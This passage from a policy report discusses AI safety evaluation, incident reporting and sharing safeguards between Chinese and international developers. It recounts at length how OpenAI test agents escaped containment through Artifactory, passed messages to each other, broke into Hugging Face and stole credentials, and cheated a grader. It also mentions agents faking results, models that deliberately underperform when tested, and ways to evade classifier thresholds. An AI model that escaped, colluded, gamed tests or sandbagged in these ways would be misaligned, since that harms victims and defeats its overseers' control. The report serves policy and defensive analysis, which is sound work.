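|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 10 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 7 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-max | Alibaba | 6 | 0.190 |
| Doubao-seed-1.8 | ByteDance | 6 | 0.170 |
| GLM-4.7 | Zhipu | 7 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 8 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 6 | 0.153 |
| Kimi-K2 | Moonshot AI | 4 | 0.063 |
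| Grok-4 | xAI | 1 | 0.012 |

The two leading models are American, but the others do not divide neatly by country. The overall scores also need careful reading, because Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, yet in their table Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 are each credited with one of the three defended targets. Without that credit, Claude's score would fall to about 0.27, and its lead over Qwen3-max would shrink from 0.145 to about 0.08. Grok-4 succeeded only once, which seems to reflect refusals or a poor fit with the agent software more than a lack of skill. The Shanghai researchers and xAI's engineers could probably settle that question in a short conversation.

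No model completed the longest attack, which ran across two linked networks. That result was out of date within a few months, when Kimi K3 succeeded in AISI's simulation.

Other Chinese organizations also test models. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* introduces a platform that compares 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, on cyber, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks. In August 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its full security results for coding models for the first time in November 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. CAICT extended its safety benchmark to frontier risks in February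 2026, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. Chinese companies can register for its 2026 assessments, according to the newsletter ChinAI. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents another set of frontier-risk tests, from the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

Chinese companies appear to publish less than these institutes do. AI Frontiers found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their Seoul summit commitments, though it also called compliance patchy worldwide. Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had worked with CAICT on evaluations of "general safety issues", which may or may not have included tests of whether models could help with weapons or hacking.

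Zhipu's joint framework with Concordia AI, published in November 2026, is a more serious contribution. Tse and colleagues argue that a developer of open-weight models should act on lower test scores than a developer that sells access, because it cannot rely on filters and monitoring to reduce some of the risk after release. If that is right, two companies that exchange results should not expect to draw the same conclusion from them. If Zhipu and OpenAI recorded the same score on the same biology test, Zhipu might have good reason to hold its model back while OpenAI sells access to its own.

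### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that a Chinese and an American developer each write a 40-question test of hacking skill, equally difficult, and run it on their own models. The Chinese model solves 12 questions (30%) and the American model 18 (45%). Each test is only a sample of the questions that the developer might have asked, so luck affects both scores. For a success rate p on n questions, the sampling variance is p(1 − p)/n, and the variances of two separate tests add up. The standard error of the difference is the square root of their sum:

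√(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.45 × 0.55/40) ≈ 0.107

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives the usual 95% margin of about 21 points. The measured gap is 15 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 points in the Chinese model's favour to 36 points in the American model's favour. The companies therefore cannot tell from these scores which model is better at hacking.

A longer test would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 15 points, each developer needs about

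(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 160 questions,

where 0.84 is the number of extra standard errors that the 80% chance requires. With 40 questions the chance is only about 29%, so the developers would miss a real gap of this size roughly seven times in ten. Good questions are expensive, however. If experts need a day or more to write and check each one, another 120 per company is a lot to ask.

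It takes less work for both companies to use the same 40 questions. Suppose the American model solves all 12 questions that the Chinese model solves, plus 6 more. If the models were equally good, each of those 6 questions would be as likely to favour one model as the other. The chance that all 6 favour the same model is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, so the gap is fairly convincing. Now suppose the Chinese model solves 4 questions that the American model fails, and the American model solves 10 that the Chinese model fails. The totals are still 12 and 18, but a split at least this uneven would come up by chance about 18% of the time. The companies can tell these two situations apart only if they share their results question by question, which also shows each company exactly what the other's model cannot yet do.

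Adding questions does not correct for unequal elicitation. For example, both developers might test the same model on 40 questions. The model always solves 4 of them, has a 50% chance of solving each of another 16 on any one attempt, and never solves the remaining 20. The American developer allows three attempts at each question and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds, while the Chinese developer allows only one.

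| | One attempt | Three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 questions it always solves | 4 | 4 |
| 16 questions it solves half the time | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 16 × 7/8 = 14 |
| 20 questions it never solves | 0 | 0 |
| Expected score | 12 of 40 (30%) | 18 of 40 (45%) |

The 15-point gap appears again, even though there is only one model. With 160 questions each, the developers would probably find the gap statistically significant and become more confident in a false conclusion.

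An agreement can easily set the number of attempts, but other differences are harder to spot, such as weeks of work on prompts and tools, or the use of a model version that no longer refuses. Liu and colleagues addressed part of this by giving every model the same software and the same number of attempts, but a common set-up can favour some models over others. Two developers could report two scores for each model, one from a common set-up and one from the best set-up its owner can build. A much higher second score would suggest that the common set-up underestimates the model.

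### Who can test whose models

*Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national security risks of China's advanced AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release their most capable systems with open weights. Outsiders can test these systems without permission. The CAISI and AISI results described earlier are among the best evidence available outside the companies.

Some of the samples are small, though. Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The average of 17 steps out of 32 is more informative because it counts progress in every attempt. CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten browser-attack tasks is compatible with a true refusal rate of up to about 30%. Even so, these tests are strong enough to show a Chinese developer where its safeguards fail, and the developer can read the results without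 any agreement with the testers.

International developers can run such tests in their own offices. They can also retrain a downloaded model to remove its refusals, as a criminal with enough money and computing power might, and so measure the danger the weights pose. Chinese developers cannot do this with closed American models, and some US companies bar them even from buying access. The Shanghai laboratory still managed to test GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. But a tester who has only the public version may mistake a refusal for a lack of skill. If a model can solve 18 of 40 questions and its safeguards block half of those, the tester records 9. That score reasonably reflects what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but it understates what a thief could do with stolen weights.

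Open-weight models are easy to test, but outsiders usually get them too late. Tse and colleagues stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never take them back. If a foreign tester finds a dangerous capability a week after release, defenders get a warning, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model, whereas a company that only sells access still could. Chinese developers therefore have more reason than American ones to want outside tests before release. A staged release, such as the one Concordia AI reports for Zhipu's GLM-5.3, might leave time for these tests.

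The Future of Life Institute records that the fullest access Zhipu has given outsiders was to a base model or a "helpful-only" version, which has no filters and no training to refuse harmful requests. Testers need such a version to measure capability without interference from safeguards. Offering a foreign developer this access would be valuable, provided it came before the weights were public.

### OpenAI and Anthropic as a test case

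OpenAI and Anthropic are fierce competitors, but they operate under the same laws and neither faces accusations of working for a foreign power. If a type of exchange fails between them, it would be hard to arrange between either company and Alibaba.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*). The aim was to find blind spots in each company's internal evaluations, according to Zeff (2025, *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*). OpenAI called it the "first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up For Research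 On Hallucinations, Jailbreaking*). The exercise found flaws in both companies' models and suggested improvements to future tests.

Most of these tests measured how a model tends to behave, which is less sensitive than what it could help a malicious user do. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* lists flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation and support for human misuse among the behaviors Anthropic looked for. Only the last is close to a dangerous capability. A company gives away little by letting a rival learn that its chatbot flatters people, so the exchange is weak evidence that competitors would share results on pathogens or cyberattacks.

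The two companies also argued over access that summer. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to reverse-engineer its models or use them to build competing products, and the company accused OpenAI's technical staff of a breach, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI replied that evaluating other companies' systems was "industry standard", PYMNTS's *Anthropic Yanks OpenAI's Access to Claude Model* reports. Anthropic then promised to keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to WIRED's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access to Claude*. But a safety tester and a competitor who wants to learn from the model may send it much the same requests, so the owner has to guess at their purpose.

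A contract can state the purpose in advance, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tried to write one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks on 21 September 2026. Early that year, the two companies and their lawyers had worked on a legally binding agreement to look for weaknesses and hidden dangers in each other's models, according to SBS's South Korean report *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*. Each company would have had API access to the other's commercial models and promised not to retain the other's data. The draft excluded unreleased models, according to AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic*. The promise on data would have made distillation a breach of contract, although neither company could easily have checked what the other had copied.

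Accounts of the outcome conflict. SBS, citing a person familiar with the talks, reports that it is unclear whether the companies finalised the deal before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) treats the negotiations as ongoing. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an investment-site article relaying a podcast, says the companies abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons". Both companies declined to comment. Hiscott and Hendrycks also describe the agreement as unfinished, so it probably lapsed, but nobody has publicly explained why.

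Ehsan himself suggests two obstacles, distillation and liability. Distillation seems the weaker explanation, because the draft covered only models already on sale and Anthropic had already promised OpenAI access for safety tests. Liability is more plausible. If a rival warns a company in writing about a danger and the company still sells the model, the warning becomes evidence in any later lawsuit. Elon Musk, who proposed in September 2026 that laboratories review each other's models before release, said the liability in such a case would be "enormous". He meant this as an argument for cross-testing, since a company would hesitate to release a model it had been warned about, but a company's lawyers might see it as a reason not to take part. Competition law is another possible obstacle. SBS notes that Dario Amodei has long worried that cooperation among the leading companies could break it.

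A Chinese and an American developer that adopted the same draft would gain different things from it. OpenAI would learn little from API access to GLM-5.2, whose weights it can already download. Zhipu would get access to closed models that it cannot otherwise examine, and its engineers could copy the outputs. In return, OpenAI would want something it cannot download, such as Zhipu's internal test results or an early look at Zhipu's next model. Few American companies are likely to accept that trade while their government accuses Chinese developers of copying.

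Comparing scores on a common test requires much less of both sides. Each developer could run 40 or more old questions on its own models, with the same number of attempts, and send the other its results for each question. Neither would need access to the other's models or receive their outputs. If the results differed from outside testers' earlier findings, the engineers would have a specific reason to discuss elicitation, and each side could check at least part of the other's answer against public evidence.

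## Reporting incidents across the border

Developers in China and elsewhere who wanted to warn each other about incidents would have to agree in advance on what to report, to whom and how quickly. Companies can schedule a joint test, but incidents happen without notice, and at first even the company responsible may not understand them. An incident report describes what a model has already done, not just what tests show it might do in the wrong hands, so other developers may have only days to check whether their models are doing the same.

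### Four kinds of report

A developer might report an incident, a near miss, a vulnerability (an exploitable flaw) or an unexpected capability (a test result well beyond what the developer had planned for). OpenAI had examples of all four in the summer of 2026, and most appear in the technical report it published on the Hugging Face attack.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, people whose passwords or data the agents took needed to know within hours, while other developers could have waited a day or two.

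A near miss leaves no victims, so the developer has time to investigate. On 8 May, an OpenAI agent could not open the files it needed to complete a spreadsheet. It tried to trick Artifactory, an internal server that supplies software packages to test machines, into fetching the files from the internet. The attempt failed, but 18 days later other agents got online with the same type of attack. The research organisation METR has documented 44 cases of agents from major developers escaping test environments, faking results or acting against users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The threshold for reporting near misses is hard to set, because agents probably make many hopeless attempts for each close call, and engineers would soon stop reading the reports if every developer reported every blocked attempt.

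A vulnerability report should go first to whoever can repair the flaw. In late June, OpenAI's agents found a way to gain administrator rights in Artifactory, and on 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the software. A wider warning before the repair would have helped attackers.

Developers may discover an unexpected capability before it causes any harm. For example, OpenAI's agents, running in separate tests, worked out how to leave each other messages and build on each other's discoveries. Companies will probably withhold such findings the longest, since disclosing them shows rivals how far ahead they are. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon be comparably capable, so an early warning would give their developers time to prepare.

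A workable scheme might look like this:

| Report | When to send it | First recipient | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | Serious harm, or an escape from the developer's controls | Victims and authorities, then other developers | Hours for victims, a few days for developers |
| Near miss | Only one control stood between the model and harm or escape | Other developers, in confidence | A few weeks |
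| Vulnerability | Others probably run the same flawed software | The software's maker, then other users | At once to the maker, after a repair to users |
| Unexpected capability | The result makes the developer change its own safeguards | A few named safety staff | After a repeat test and before release |

A single rule for all four would work badly. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that near misses should mostly be reported voluntarily. If a compulsory rule is too broad, serious reports get lost among minor ones and companies become reluctant to volunteer early warnings. The argument is sound, although the Forum's members are AI companies that would have to obey such rules and so have an interest in keeping them narrow.

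Both sides would also need to define these terms the same way. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* puts shared definitions first among the tasks of a standing government dialogue whose working groups would include industry representatives. GCSP's July 2026 commentary, *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, suggests a common list of critical incidents that includes theft of model weights, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, and deception that gets past safety measures.

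### What a report would contain

Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), is a good model for a first report because it covers most of what another company would need.

An attacker uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in Hugging Face's processing software. The attacker ran code on one machine, collected passwords and keys, and moved through several groups of servers over a weekend. This description could help an engineer elsewhere recognise a similar attack, but would not make the attack easy to repeat.

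**Which class of system.** Hugging Face knew that autonomous agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used. A developer reporting on its own model would know more. Without naming the model, it could say whether the weights are public, whether the model was in training, testing or use, what tools it had, and which safeguards were off. First answers may be wrong, so the form should allow corrections. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) called one of the models involved "pre-release", which would lead a rival to expect a new product. A week later the company explained that the model was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

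The victim and the developer may honestly give different answers about whether an incident is continuing. Hugging Face had removed the attacker and rebuilt the affected machines, but it could not know that OpenAI's agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own network, where they continued until 19 July.

Hugging Face was still checking whether the attacker had reached customer data and promised to contact anyone affected. A report to foreign companies should describe those who may be affected by group, such as everyone who stores access keys with a certain service, and name individuals only in private messages.

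Advice on what others should check is the most useful part of an incident report for its recipients, and it usually reveals the least about the sender. Hugging Face, for example, advised users to replace their access keys and review recent activity on their accounts.

A report between rivals needs a section on what the sender is withholding, which Hugging Face's notice lacked. If a company writes that it is holding back the details of a flaw until the maker repairs it, readers know that the report is incomplete and roughly when the details may follow. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes a related statement that, except where noted, OpenAI's redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

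GCSP's commentary proposes a deadline of about 72 hours. That is long enough to fill in these six fields if "not yet known" counts as an answer, but not to establish the cause. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines requiring a finished analysis lead to unreliable reports. Developers could send a short first report within three days and a fuller one some weeks later.

### Anonymous reports from so few companies

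A company is more likely to admit a mistake if nobody can trace the report back to it. The simplest method is to remove the names and describe the systems in general terms. An intermediary could also rewrite the text so that the style doesn't identify the company, and release several reports together some weeks later. If the intermediary knows who sent each report, it can pass on questions from other companies without telling them who the sender is.

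Sending a report can itself identify a company, for instance if its safety staff suddenly cancel their other meetings. To avoid this, every participant could send the intermediary a form of similar length each month, even if it has nothing to report.

The small number of frontier developers makes it difficult to hide who sent a report. Aviation can draw confidential reports from many pilots and airlines, but there are only about thirteen leading AI developers, seven in China and six elsewhere. If a report shows that the sender is outside China, six candidates remain. If it also shows that the sender mainly sells access to its models, perhaps four remain. If the sender's agents also found unknown flaws in widely used software, informed readers can probably narrow the list to two or three. Each detail shared by half of the remaining companies halves the list, so about four such details are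 enough to identify the sender (log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7), and a useful report contains more than four.

The same difficulty arises under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which provides for anonymous public summaries of incidents. As of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only developers publicly known to fall under the law, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Readers of an anonymous summary at that time would have had only two known candidates for the developer involved.

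OpenAI's technical report on the attack does not name one affected company, calling it "Organization 1". The report does say that agents used a customer's account there to store software images, because the attack would make no sense without that detail. Only a limited number of companies offer that service, so the detail narrows down which company it could be.

Anonymous reporting works better for near misses than for incidents. When an attack has an outside victim, the victim may publish its own account, and reporters will try to identify the developer. A developer can keep a near miss private, and the useful advice is often general, such as "check whether agents in separate tests can write to the same server".

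### Existing duties to report

In California, SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority such as the police within 24 hours, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, so a victim does not have to wait for the developer.

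New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, which may accept federal reporting standards instead, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. China's 2025 measures on cybersecurity incidents are broader in that they cover damage to networks and data whether or not AI is involved, but they were not written to address models that escape. According to GCSP's commentary, China's frameworks require rapid reporting of serious incidents.

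| Rule | Events covered | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, such as loss of control or malicious misuse | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| New York, RAISE Act | A similar list of critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
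| EU, AI Act | Serious incidents, including deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure | AI Office | Without undue delay |
| China, 2025 measures | Attacks and faults that damage networks or data | Chinese authorities | Rapid, for serious incidents |

None of these rules provides for sending reports to a foreign company. California must even restrict reports about a developer's internal use of its models to staff with a specific need to know. The law firm Fisher Phillips notes that the state will publish anonymized summaries once a year from 2027. A Chinese developer could read these, but a warning could be many months old by the time it appears.

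The American thresholds are also high. According to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, New York counts loss of control or unauthorised access to model weights as an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts a catastrophic risk that materialises, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception happens outside an evaluation and increases catastrophic risk. A California Assembly legislative analysis describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

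By this standard, OpenAI might not have had to report the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, no published account describes damage close to a billion dollars, and the agents got around OpenAI's controls during an evaluation. New York's law was not yet in force, but California uses some of the same key definitions. The Chinese rules would probably have covered a similar event more easily, because the agents also took over part of OpenAI's own network, which a Chinese company would have had to treat as a cybersecurity incident.

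These duties may soon change. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes new proposals in California for emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, along with an updated federal bill. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The EU's law applies to any company that sells a covered model in Europe, so in principle Chinese and American developers could both have to report to the EU's AI Office. This might let officials notice when the same failure occurs in both countries' models.

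Seven companies, including the American firms OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft and the French firm Mistral, also signed a voluntary, French-led text in November that supports better incident reporting. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) reports that the announcement set no timetable or penalties. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement.

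### The Frontier Model Forum

The closest thing to a reporting channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The members taking part are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. No Chinese developer takes part, nor do xAI and Mistral.

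The agreement covers flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It also covers threats to models, including attempts to steal or tamper with them, and dangerous capabilities in areas such as biological weapons, hacking and autonomous action. Members may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving evaluations or preparing for incidents.

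The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, says that members have shared collections of jailbreaks, security flaws and improved safety procedures. The Forum credits this with concrete improvements at member companies but gives no example that outsiders could check. Still, its lawyers have shown that direct competitors can write rules for sharing sensitive findings that protect trade secrets and respect competition law, and a cross-border group could copy much of that work.

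The Forum plans to test sharing information with frontier companies that are not members, but has not said whether these could include Chinese companies. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies, all Forum members, were already exchanging information through it to detect distillation by Chinese competitors. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to the fuller version that Hindustan Times published as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*.

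An Alibaba engineer in such a group would be working with people who were trying to identify Alibaba's accounts. Members would also hesitate to describe a new jailbreak in front of a company they suspect of misusing their models. A separate group that dealt only with incidents and near misses would avoid some of these problems. The Forum's existing members could keep their discussions of distillation private and send the new group only the warnings they were willing to share.

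### The Hugging Face attack as a worked case

If a channel had linked the main Chinese and international developers in the summer of 2026, with an intermediary to pass on their reports, it could have been most useful before the attack began. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, security staff traced suspicious activity to agents using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed warnings.

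A report in late May would have given Chinese developers about six weeks to look for the same problem. Writing one might have helped OpenAI too. The managers who dealt with Artifactory's failure on 5 July did not understand why the message board mattered, and someone might have had to explain it to fill in a section on what other companies should check. But OpenAI's lawyers would probably have objected, because the report could have become evidence against the company after the July attack.

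From 11 to 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of source code. OpenAI had not connected its tests with any break-in, so even with a perfect channel it would have had nothing to report during the attack.

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July, and Chinese developers could read it at the same time as everyone else. The notice mattered to them because they publish their models on the platform, where roughly 70% of modified models build on Chinese originals, according to the consultancy Trivium China. These developers could replace their access keys and check whether anyone had altered their files, although Hugging Face had found no tampering with public models.

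Developers could also use a channel to check whether the attacking agents were their own. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it did so only as a worried customer. It did not yet know whether the agents were its own, and nobody outside the company could rule that out. Through a channel, Hugging Face could have sent every developer a list of accounts and internet addresses from its logs and asked them to search for matches. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, both had found the same account on Organization 1's service, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. A systematic search might have found the connection a day or two earlier. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to the police, and its lawyers would have wanted to consult them and remove customer data before sharing the list. OpenAI's lawyers would have resisted any answer that sounded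 like an admission before the facts were clear.

On 20 July, OpenAI established that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It went public the next day, so a private channel would have given Chinese developers the basic facts only one day earlier. But OpenAI already knew more than it published. According to Fortune (2026), its staff shut down 311 storage areas that the agents had used to exchange messages on 20 July, but the public first heard about the message board at a security conference on 5 August.

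OpenAI could therefore have told other developers 16 days sooner that agents in separate tests were working together. A Chinese company that ran hacking tests on a shared server could have searched the server for messages between agents that afternoon, without needing OpenAI's model, OpenAI's test questions or the details of any flaw.

OpenAI's lawyers would probably have allowed a short warning of this kind more readily than other disclosures. They had strong reasons to withhold the name of the flawed software, which the company published on 28 July, because a fix might not have been ready. They would also have wanted to protect Organization 1 and avoid describing the unreleased model. Outside lawyers took part in the company's investigation, assisted by the security firm CrowdStrike. American companies often set up investigations this way to keep findings out of later lawsuits, and giving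 the findings to a competitor can weaken that protection.

In late July, Hugging Face published a more detailed technical account of the attack. The security company Elastic matched each stage to rules in its software that detect such behaviour. Elastic was advertising its own product, but its post shows that outsiders can use a detailed report without talking to the victim, as a security team in Shenzhen could have done.

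On **26 August**, OpenAI published its technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, based on six days at OpenAI's offices. The reports changed the explanation of the attack. In July, OpenAI had said that the agents were looking for answers to the test. It now added that most already had the right answers through cheating, but expected that the scoring program might also check how they had found them. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this. A Chinese developer that acted on the July account would have hidden the test answers better. The August account also gave a reason to change the test, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Developers could remove impossible tasks or give agents an acceptable way to give up.

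By then anyone could read the reports, so a channel would have been useful mainly for asking questions. METR and Redwood had examined only 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI chose, when about 1,200 agents used the message board (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Foreign engineers would have wanted to know what happened in May and June and how training had made the agents so persistent. OpenAI's lawyers would probably have refused to hand over full logs or training details, because these could expose other victims and help a competitor build a similar model.

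### If the developer were Chinese

Many people doubt that a Chinese company would be as open. The episode summary of a Trivium China podcast with the technology analyst Kendra Schaefer says China's handling of COVID-19 suggests that Beijing "would shut the door rather than share what happened" after a major AI incident. The summary also says that China takes AI risk seriously, so this prediction does not depend on China being indifferent to safety.

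A Chinese developer's agents could break into an American company during a test, and the developer might recognise its agents in a notice the victim publishes five days later. When OpenAI made such a connection, it told Hugging Face the same day. The Chinese developer would first have to deal with its own authorities, and China's ban on sending undisclosed vulnerabilities abroad could stop it from explaining how the agents got in. Even if Beijing did nothing, the developer might keep quiet, because telling the victim would amount to admitting unauthorised access to an American company at a time when US agencies already accuse Chinese developers of malicious campaigns.

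COVID-19 is a mixed precedent for reporting AI incidents. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and laboratories abroad used it to develop tests, but officials restricted other information about the outbreak. If an AI incident followed the same pattern, foreign developers might receive some technical facts quickly and an honest account of the cause late or never. They could still use those facts to check their own servers, even without knowing whose mistake caused the incident.

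Beijing would also have a reason to report an incident. Washington could mistake an attack by a Chinese company's AI agents for a Chinese state operation and might respond accordingly. A quick message that a test had gone wrong and was now over could prevent this, if Washington believed it. The two American companies confirmed their connection by comparing the credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken with those that Hugging Face knew it had lost. A Chinese developer could prove its involvement in the same way, without showing anyone its model. The victim would find it harder to verify that the event was an accident, but it could check whether the attacks stopped. The message could go through the government incident channel that China has agreed to in principle, though nobody has yet shown that the channel works.

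An incident with no victim outside China would be a harder test. A foreign company would have no logs of its own and might never hear about it. If the developer had already published the model's weights, outsiders could study the model, but they would not know what to look for.

Silence in such a case wouldn't be unique to China. OpenAI did not publish its warning signs from May and June until late August, after an outside victim had made the attack public. If its agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, foreign developers might have learned nothing. The claim about Beijing is probably right for the causes of a serious incident, especially one that embarrasses officials. It is less convincing for a short warning about what others should check, particularly if both sides have agreed on the form beforehand and already used it for near misses.

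## Exchanging knowledge about safeguards

A developer that receives a warning still needs to know how to protect its own model. Another developer may already have solved the problem. Explaining the solution can help the receiver protect people, but it can also help an attacker get around the safeguard or improve a competitor's product. Chinese and international developers have no known arrangement for exchanging such knowledge, and most proposals concern talks between governments or scholars.

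*A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) offers a rule of thumb for those talks. If a technique would make a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to adopt it. The rule is sensible, but it is hard to apply because nobody can measure safety and capability on the same scale, and it doesn't account for what an attacker might learn. Dividing a safeguard into parts usually helps, since some parts are much more sensitive than others.

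### Six kinds of safeguard

| Safeguard | What a developer could share | What it should keep private |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Rules on what to refuse, ways to check for needless refusals | Dangerous example answers, prompts that still get through |
| Input and output classifiers | Overall design, error rates | Training data, thresholds |
| Account checks and monitoring | General warning signs, steps for suspending an account | Customer data, exact detection rules |
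| Containment of agents | Network design, failures it has already repaired | Open flaws, details of tests still in use |
| Protection of weights | List of controls, experience with staff | Layout of its own network, known gaps |
| Release decisions | Criteria, stages, who can stop a release | Launch dates, results for unreleased models |

In refusal training, a developer shows a model many requests along with the answers it should give. The rules on what to refuse could be quite useful to other developers but are of little use to attackers, who can find out most of them by asking the model. Concordia AI reports that most of the coding models tested by the state think tank CAICT had too few safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

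But better refusal training also makes a product more attractive. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated the July attack, the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified its attempts to analyse the attackers' methods as an attack and blocked them. A company that has learned to tell defenders from attackers has a selling point, and may not want to explain how it did so.

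A classifier is a separate program that scores how dangerous a request or answer is. Suppose it gives each request a score from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.8. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier and knows the threshold can reword a request in private until it scores 0.79. An attacker without them has to test rewordings on the live service, where every blocked attempt gives the developer another chance to notice.

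The design is much less sensitive. A developer might explain that a fast classifier checks every request and a slower one rechecks whatever the first one flags. The second check is useful because malicious requests are rare. If 100 of 10 million daily requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If the second classifier still flags 95% of those malicious requests and clears 95% of the harmless ones, about 90 malicious and 500 harmless requests will be blocked. The share of blocked requests that are malicious rises from about 1% to 15%. A competitor that adopted this design would have happier customers and a better product, but mainly because it could leave the safeguard on without blocking so many harmless requests.

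Account monitoring is harder to discuss. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", and that it banned and reported accounts that had misused its models. Those people could move to another company's model, so sharing a general description of the warning signs would help other developers, but sharing the exact detection rules would help offenders avoid them. Sharing the exact signs of distillation that American companies look for would carry the same risk.

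Knowledge about containment looks easier to share, because advice on confining an agent doesn't help someone who wants it to break into other people's computers. Chinese officials also care about the problem. In May 2026, three government bodies issued a policy that requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*. China is also drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Developers should still keep private how they build a particular test. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, describes models that realised they were being tested and deliberately performed worse.

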